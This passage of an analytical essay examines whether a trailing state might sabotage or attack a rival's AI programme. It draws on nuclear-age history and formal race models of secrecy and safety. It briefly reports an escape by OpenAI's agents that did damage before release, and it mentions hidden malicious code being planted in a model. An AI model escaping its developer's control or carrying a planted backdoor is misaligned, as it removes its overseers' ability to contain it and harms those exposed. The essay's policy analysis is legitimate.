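Iraq responded to the raid with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Some scholars think the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, while others think the reactor was poorly suited to making one and that the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined. An attack on a data centre could similarly drive the rival's AI work into hidden, better protected sites.

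Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran in 2025. Neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons. No state has bombed the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from growing. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other over AI would break with that record.

### A trailing state that did attack

Every government that considered an attack in these three cases was ahead. Israel, for example, had probably been nuclear-armed since the late 1960s. This pattern fits Burdette and Demelash's finding, but it arose partly because the states that were ahead also had the bombers to attack.

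Japan in 1941 shows that a trailing state can attack a stronger one. The United States had begun a huge naval expansion in 1940, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944. The United States then cut off Japan's oil, most of which came from American suppliers. Japanese leaders seriously doubted they could win a long war, but they attacked Pearl Harbor because the alternative was to give up much of what they had conquered in China.

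Export controls on chips resemble the oil embargo on Japan, since both use a trailing side's dependence on foreign supplies to hold it back. But Japan's armed forces could not operate without oil, and its stocks would have lasted about two years. Chinese labs are only months behind despite the controls, and Beijing discourages them from buying American chips. China also has nuclear weapons and can trade with most of the world, so it has more to lose from a war and less reason to feel trapped. The comparison would be closer if the controls threatened something China's government could not do without.

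### What an attack on AI could destroy

The Osirak reactor was a single building that Iraq could not copy. A finished AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that fits on a few hard drives, so its developer can keep copies in many places. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips that could run the model, but copies stored elsewhere would survive.

An attacker that wanted to stop a model from being built would have to act before training was complete, when it would know least about what the model could do. Once the model existed, the attacker would have to destroy enough chips to keep it from doing much useful work. Oscar Delaney points out in an essay for IAPS that chips are currently concentrated in a fairly small number of places, which makes destroying them easier. The leader could hide or disperse them, but that would take time and money, and the trailing side might catch up in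 the meantime.

Because model weights are easy to copy, a trailing state could steal them instead of attacking, much as the Soviet Union stole atomic bomb designs in the 1940s. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. But a state with too few chips to run a stolen model might prefer to destroy the leader's chips.

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran (Balents, 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*). According to Balents, these were the first deliberate physical attacks on private data centres in military history. Iran then published a target list of dozens of facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

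Iran's attack on data centres weakens one of Delaney's reasons for expecting restraint, which was that missile strikes on civilian AI projects lie far outside accepted behaviour. But Iran was already at war and was retaliating against an enemy's companies in neighbouring countries, not trying to stop the United States from building a more powerful AI. The attack shows that data centres are vulnerable in wartime, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a state would start a war to hit them.

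### Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

A trailing state with a secure nuclear arsenal has less to fear from the leader, which could not safely invade it. It also has more to lose by attacking a leader whose arsenal is secure. Much of the case for expecting peace therefore depends on whether advanced AI could make nuclear weapons useless.

Delaney thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear rival, at least at first, because the leader would have to disable almost the whole arsenal before its rival noticed and reacted. States can keep nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, which protects them from hacking. Delaney also considered tiny drones that would use small explosions to block missile launchers, and thought such an attack might still leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

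In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives further reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would work. Nobody could test one under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways of delivering them. He also thinks AI could not provide a perfect defence against the surviving missiles.

Even a very reliable disarming strike could leave some missiles intact. If a state has 100 missiles and an attacker can destroy each with 99 percent reliability, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives, assuming the failures are independent. With 99.9 percent reliability, the chance is about 10 percent, which is still a high risk of losing a city. The calculation doesn't hold if all the missiles share a weakness, such as one command network that an attacker could shut down. AI might be good at finding such weaknesses.

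Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) described a more worrying possibility in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the next decade would bring a century of ordinary progress. The United States would then have to rely on submarines designed when submarines were very hard to find. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and Pruet and colleagues list the prospect of a decisive advantage among the open questions. Faster research would presumably also help designers of submarines and decoys. But a state that fears losing its deterrent within ten years has a reason to act while its deterrent still works.

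Even a leading state that could win a war might not want one. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that makes victory almost certain from one that also lets the leading state win with almost no loss. Confronting China could still endanger American cities or divert resources from rapid economic growth. This might reassure China's leaders somewhat, but they could not be sure that a future American government would make the same calculation.

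Nuclear deterrence does less to prevent minor attacks than major ones. A state may think it can get away with small acts of sabotage because its rival does not want to risk nuclear war over them. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox.

### Sabotage short of war

Delaney lists six ways for China to slow American AI, from the mildest to the most severe:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
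- sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes
- small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would damage electronics across much of the country

Delaney thinks each of the more severe attacks is much less likely than the milder ones. Cyberattacks are already a normal part of international rivalry, and they might work without destroying anything. If China planted hidden malicious code in an American model, or only claimed to have, the United States might hesitate to use that model in its armed forces.

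Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do and to assemble enough experts for a sophisticated, large-scale attack. AI agents could supply some of the missing expertise, but they would probably help the leader most, since it would have the best agents. This is another reason to expect attacks from the leader.

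Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, describes three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects. A state can protect its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive through openness and shared technology. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish, so protection and reassurance matter more there. As a form of reassurance, Delaney suggests that American companies build their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a successor without this rule. The American government might not agree to limit itself this way, and China would need a way to check that it had.

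Delaney estimates a 42 percent chance of serious Chinese sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of both is about 25 percent. That leaves about a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States carries on. This last outcome may be the most dangerous, because China would have to choose between accepting American superintelligence and moving to harsher attacks.

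These rough guesses do not contradict Burdette and Demelash's finding, which is about war rather than sabotage in general. Both could be right if China is fairly likely to interfere with American AI but unlikely to bomb it.

China may also not be alarmed in time. CNAS says that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Delaney similarly observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they remain sceptical, China may not see the danger coming, and so may not attack. But its view could change suddenly, when the lead was already wide and there was little time to negotiate.

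Delaney notes that Russia cannot compete in AI and so might have more reason than China to sabotage it. Models of two-sided races leave out this possibility. A narrow American lead over China might reassure Beijing without reassuring Moscow. Delaney also thinks a war over Taiwan would make attacks on American data centres much easier to imagine. Johnson's advisers similarly thought a war begun for other reasons might justify striking China's nuclear sites.

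### Planning for strikes on China

The most detailed recent discussion of an attack by a trailing state has the United States as the attacker. *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes (CNAS, 27 August 2026), recommends that American officials run an exercise to work out when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI.

In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes discussed how a trailing state could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and thought that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also observed that conventional bombs can destroy data centres. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes his warning that such strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

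Stokes had in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough that brought China close to AGI before the United States. At an event in early September, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking Chinese data centres over how China might use them in the future the height of recklessness.

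Although the proposal is a think tank's advice and recommends planning for an attack rather than making one, it shows that a specialist in the leading country takes preventive attack seriously when he imagines his own side falling behind. There is no obvious reason why Chinese planners would reason differently. The proposal also shows that a planner would first have to settle many questions, including which buildings to hit and how to keep the strikes from starting a general war. American officials faced similar questions about China in 1964 and decided against attacking, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

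Preparing for such decisions may affect how likely they are. The newsletter Import AI drew this lesson from the RAND paper, which it took to mean that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It described a dilemma for people who advise governments, who can either explain to officials how much AI might change the world or say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Saying little seems irresponsible, and it would leave officials badly prepared for a sudden breakthrough. But an exercise like the one Stokes recommends would teach them why they might want to attack as well as how dangerous an attack would be.

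## How uncertainty about the lead changes the answer

Officials who plan for an attack on a rival's AI, or decide how hard to race against that rival, have to rely on estimates of the lead that may be badly wrong. Formal models only partly support the idea that better information would make these decisions safer. In some models, rivals take more risks when they know their exact positions in the race than when they know nothing about them.

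### What each side knows

In the basic race model by Armstrong and colleagues, both teams know the size of the lead. Two other versions cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that do not know even that. The table shows the average risk of disaster for two teams that follow the strategies Armstrong and colleagues derived, if every capability within the range is equally likely.

| Enmity | Range of capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
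|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, enmity is at its maximum and capabilities run from 0 to 2. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it gives up a tenth of full precautions, its chance rises to about 55 percent, which adds 0.05 to its expected payoff. But it also adds a 10 percent risk of disaster to the half of all races it would have won anyway, which lowers the payoff by the same amount, so it gains nothing by reducing precautions. This result is sensitive to the range of capabilities, since the risk of disaster would be 10 percent if they ran only from 0 to 1.8.

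A team that knows its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. A strong team expects to win, so it takes more precautions to avoid spoiling its own success, while a weak team gambles by taking few. Because the stronger team always wins, this gambling does harm only if both teams are weak. In about 6 percent of races, the winner takes less than a quarter of full precautions.

When both teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's precautions depend on its lead, so even two very capable teams take few precautions if they are nearly level. The winner takes less than a quarter of full precautions in about 23 percent of races. Public knowledge also makes a quarter of races completely safe, because the trailing team sees that it is too far behind to gain by competing. At maximum enmity, this benefit is too small to offset the danger in close races. At an enmity of 0.5,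 a smaller lead is enough to make a race completely safe, and in the last row of the table public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers knew almost nothing about where they stood in the race, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. This is less true of companies that can compare their models with their rivals' every few weeks. It may still be true of the race to superintelligence, since nobody knows how far away that is.

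They suggested that teams share more of what they know when enmity is low and skill matters little, and keep it secret otherwise. They also warned that secrecy can damage the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement. An agreement to slow down could reduce the risk more than secrecy does, so the advice to hide information is weakest where rivals have some hope of a deal.

### When a small advantage may not win

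In these calculations the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and found that public knowledge is often the safer condition. If one side's score is higher than the other's by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If *m* is 6, an advantage of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and if *m* is 50, it wins more than 99 percent of the time.

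In the main example, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

Public knowledge of the lead's size makes rivals compete less if they are far apart, but cut their precautions drastically if they are close. Luck quickly weakens the second effect, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory in a close race. In the model, where a lower *m* means more luck, two sides that know they are level each choose a safety level of only 0.04 when *m* is 50, but 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.74 when *m* is 3.

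A race with private knowledge becomes safer more slowly as luck increases. The winner usually has a comfortable advantage, so a little luck hardly changes its chance of winning and gives it little reason to change its precautions. Knowing nothing is at least as safe as private knowledge, however decisive the race is.

Whether openness would make an AI race safer depends partly on how decisive the race is, and decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low while researchers are unsure what will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily to build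 one first.

If AI follows the same pattern, openness would help early in the race and become dangerous near the end. But the atomic example does not isolate the effect of decisiveness, because the war also spread between 1939 and 1942 and the United States joined it. That would have increased secrecy and haste even if the physics had remained uncertain.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer other cases that fit their model. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the two sides were close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases only illustrate the model, and each has other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for example, had little ability to build nuclear weapons even if they had known about its programme.

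They also modeled races in which the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. These races are more dangerous whatever the two sides know, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This is a reason to doubt that changing only what the two sides know would make an AI race safe.

### How secrecy makes restraint harder

Over a longer race, secrecy affects whether rivals can trust each other to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh extended their two-firm pacing model to cover hidden progress. In the extended version, each firm keeps its newest AI secret for a fixed period before deploying it, and the AI produces neither profit nor risk until then.

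A firm that has agreed to pace itself can race in secret until its rival finds out. The rival will then start racing too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the rival never closes the gap. The longer the cheating goes undetected, the larger this permanent lead and the stronger the temptation to cheat.

At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. The table gives that length for the earlier example, in which safety research moves at half racing speed, but now with a constant risk above the safety threshold. It converts the model's units into months by assuming that a racing firm would double its profits every six months if its rival stood still.

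| Effective hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 1.5 months |
| 0.75 | 4.6 months |
| 0.9 | 10.5 months |
| 1 or more | Pacing can survive any lag |

The months are only illustrative. Under this conversion, the firms value a dollar they will earn a year from now at about 12 cents, which makes them far more impatient than most real companies. If they valued it at 35 cents, the longest lag at a hazard of 0.75 would rise from 4.6 months to about 11. More patient firms can therefore tolerate more secrecy, but a long enough lag still ends restraint at this level of risk.

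Fudenberg and Koh concluded that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could serve this purpose if rivals believed their reports and accepted similar evaluators themselves. This would be much harder between the United States and China, because each government would have to show outsiders work it regards as a military secret.

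The model probably understates the danger of secrecy, because it assumes undeployed AI is harmless. The escape of OpenAI's agents showed that an AI can do damage before its developer releases it. A long lag would then hide this danger as well as the cheating.

### Doubts about whether the rival would ever stop

Even if a rival were completely honest about its capabilities, that would not reveal whether it is willing to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this uncertainty with two firms that each advance at full speed until they stop for good. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing, and both firms keep the profits from what they have already built.

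If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they do not race past a certain level of risk. A firm at that level knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster, even though each would prefer that both stop.

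They then supposed that each firm might be "crazy", meaning it will never stop, whatever its rival does. Better monitoring can then have a surprising effect. In their main example, if time is measured in years, a race has about a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster within its first year. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What rational firms do |
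|---|---|
| 4 years | They may stop together, or both may race until disaster |
| 1 year | They race until disaster |
| 6 months | They gain by stopping first, so racing forever is no longer stable |

If it takes four years for a firm to learn that its rival has stopped racing, waiting for proof is very dangerous, so two firms that expect to stop on the same day may both do so. If the delay is one year, each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof, so neither stops. If the delay is six months, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make the risk worthwhile.

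The firms in the example need so little trust in each other because racing is so dangerous and stopping together is worth so much. If disaster were less likely, they would need more. More generally, modest improvements in monitoring could undermine a plan for both sides to stop at once, while larger improvements could make it safe for one side to stop first.

This warning applies best to a permanent halt. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* cannot restart, so they lose more by stopping first than a real developer would. A real developer that paused and then caught its rival cheating could start again, although it would have lost some ground. For a reversible slowdown, the pacing model is probably the better guide, and in that model shorter lags never make restraint harder.

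### Hidden programmes and preventive attack

Secrecy can also lead to war. Fearon's inequality assumes that the trailing side knows how far the balance of power will shift. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state can choose whether to make.

In their model, peace prevails if the investment is fully visible, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. A state that can hide the investment may hope to finish before anyone can react. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists.

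Suppose the rival would lose 20 units by attacking and 100 if the other state completed a secret programme. If an attack is sure to stop the programme, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the programme exists is above 20 percent. If the rival attacks at exactly that threshold, it will hit a state with no secret programme four times out of five. If better weapons reduce the loss from attacking to 10, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and attacks at that threshold will be mistaken nine times out of ten.

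The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 partly fits this pattern. The United States suspected hidden weapons programmes, attacked, and found no active nuclear programme. But Iraq had readmitted inspectors before the war, and their findings did not change the American decision. The United States may instead have decided that fighting would cost less than containing Iraq for many more years. Powell described this cause of war as one that requires no shift in power.

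Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that inspections showing whether a data centre was automating AI research would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. Inspections would deter the research itself only if the other side could credibly threaten to attack. That threat is doubtful between two nuclear powers, so the leading country might continue the research openly.

Governments also have to guess how close a known programme is to finishing. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) modelled a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. Luck affects how fast the programme advances and when the observer learns of its progress. The observer may therefore wait too long and face a surprise bomb, or attack a programme that was not close to success.

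Historical data suggest that estimates of when a rival will complete a nuclear bomb affect decisions about preventive attack. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 peacetime cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of the cases where intelligence estimated that the bomb was less than four years away, compared with 1.9 percent of the others. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the bomb seemed close. But attacks were rare even then, and their small number makes the comparison uncertain.

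Less accurate estimates of when a rival will complete its AI programme can lead a government to attack earlier. Suppose the government will accept only a 5 percent chance of acting too late, and that its errors about the completion date follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those errors is three months, the government can wait until about five months before the expected date. If the standard deviation is 12 months, the government has to act about 20 months before, which leaves much less time to negotiate or to learn that the programme has failed.

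Better intelligence can therefore prevent some wars, but Bas and Coe found that it may also encourage the state being watched to start a programme. A state with good intelligence will feel safe tolerating a rival's programme while it is far from success, but the programme may then advance faster than expected. Better monitoring of American AI might similarly reassure China for some years but fail to prevent a later crisis if automated research suddenly sped up American progress.

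### The missile gap

The best-known mistake about a lead in the nuclear age was the American belief in a "missile gap" in the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

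Many Americans believed the boasts because Sputnik had shown that Soviet rockets were good. President Eisenhower had reason to doubt them, since photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no large missile force, but he did not want to reveal the secret flights. High estimates also helped the Air Force argue for more missiles of its own. John F. Kennedy then made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

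Khrushchev hoped the United States would give up the race and make concessions. Instead, it built missiles faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this with their private-knowledge case, in which a side that thinks it is weak takes more risks. They suggest the Americans might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. Their suggestion is speculative, because Sputnik publicly proved Soviet ability and also made the United States hurry.

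The United States' mistaken belief that it was behind in missiles cannot explain its whole build-up. It had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Political promises, military demands and plans already under way could keep a race going after its original justification had disappeared. Correcting a mistaken belief about who leads in AI might therefore slow the race less than people hope.

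The United States also raced against an overestimated rival when it built the atomic bomb. It feared that Germany would get the bomb first, although the German project was far behind. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to support research on chain reactions, but in 1947 *Newsweek* quoted him as saying that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some scientists remained uneasy until the first test.

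Discovering a lead can also create dangers. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen studied a limited first strike on Soviet nuclear forces, which American intelligence now knew to be small. Kennedy did not adopt the plan. On 21 October his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that after a Soviet first strike the United States could retaliate with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in that strike.

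Seven months later, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much the American disclosure contributed. Some think he mainly wanted to improve the nuclear balance quickly, since shorter-range missiles in Cuba could reach much of the United States. Others put more weight on protecting Cuba after the failed American-backed invasion of April 1961, or on gaining leverage over Berlin. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that his main purpose was to defend Cuba, but he also mentioned the balance of power.

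Khrushchev already knew that his country was behind. He learned from Gilpatric's speech that the Americans knew it too, so he could no longer rely on bluffing. The Cuban deployment is therefore better evidence of what a trailing side may do when its rival discovers its weakness than of what it does when it learns its true position. China may be in the opposite situation with AI, because it does not know what American companies have kept private. It could learn something new about its own weakness from an American disclosure.

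### Mistakes by each side

The models can also show which mistakes about the lead do the most harm. Suppose the true lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model is 0.4 and enmity is 1. A leader that knows this chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. Now suppose the leader misjudges the lead, while the trailing side knows both the true lead and the leader's chosen safety level.

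| Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety level | Who wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | Leader | 65% |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | Trailing side | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Trailing side | 80% |

A leader that underestimates its lead gives up some safety unnecessarily. A small overestimate is much worse than a small underestimate, because the leader's extra caution slows it just enough for the trailing side to overtake it by abandoning nearly all precautions. The difference would be smaller if luck also affected the race, since a tiny advantage would no longer decide the winner. Even so, it gives a cautious leader a reason to keep part of its lead in reserve when it slows down.

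Both sides can also misjudge the lead at the same time. If the United States thinks China has caught up, while China thinks secret American models are far ahead, both may rush. An accurate public estimate would calm the United States, but it would calm China only if the true gap were small enough for China to tolerate.

Too much confidence in an estimate can be dangerous even when the estimate is reasonable. Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that certainty about an opponent's military strength makes peace more likely when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when leaders are surer than they should be. Schub thought this overconfidence was most common when governments excluded their diplomats from making estimates, or when leaders had no combat experience. Secrecy around AI could encourage the same error by limiting discussion to a few technical and intelligence officials.

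The table sets out the likely effects of each mistake on the two kinds of stability.

| Mistake | Crisis stability | Arms-race stability |
|---|---|---|
| The leader overestimates its lead | Worse if it makes threats or attacks because it thinks its rival cannot respond | Better while it slows down, but worse if its rival overtakes it and it then rushes to recover |
| The leader underestimates its lead | Mixed, because it has less confidence in attacking but more fear of an attack by its rival | Worse, because it races harder than it needs to, as the United States did during the missile gap |
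| The trailing side overestimates the gap | Worse if it fears for its survival and thinks an attack could still work, but better if it thinks an attack is hopeless | Better if it gives up the race, but worse if it gambles on an unsafe system |
| The trailing side underestimates the gap | Better while the belief lasts, but worse if a sudden disclosure makes its position look desperate | Worse if it cuts precautions to win a race that it wrongly thinks is close |
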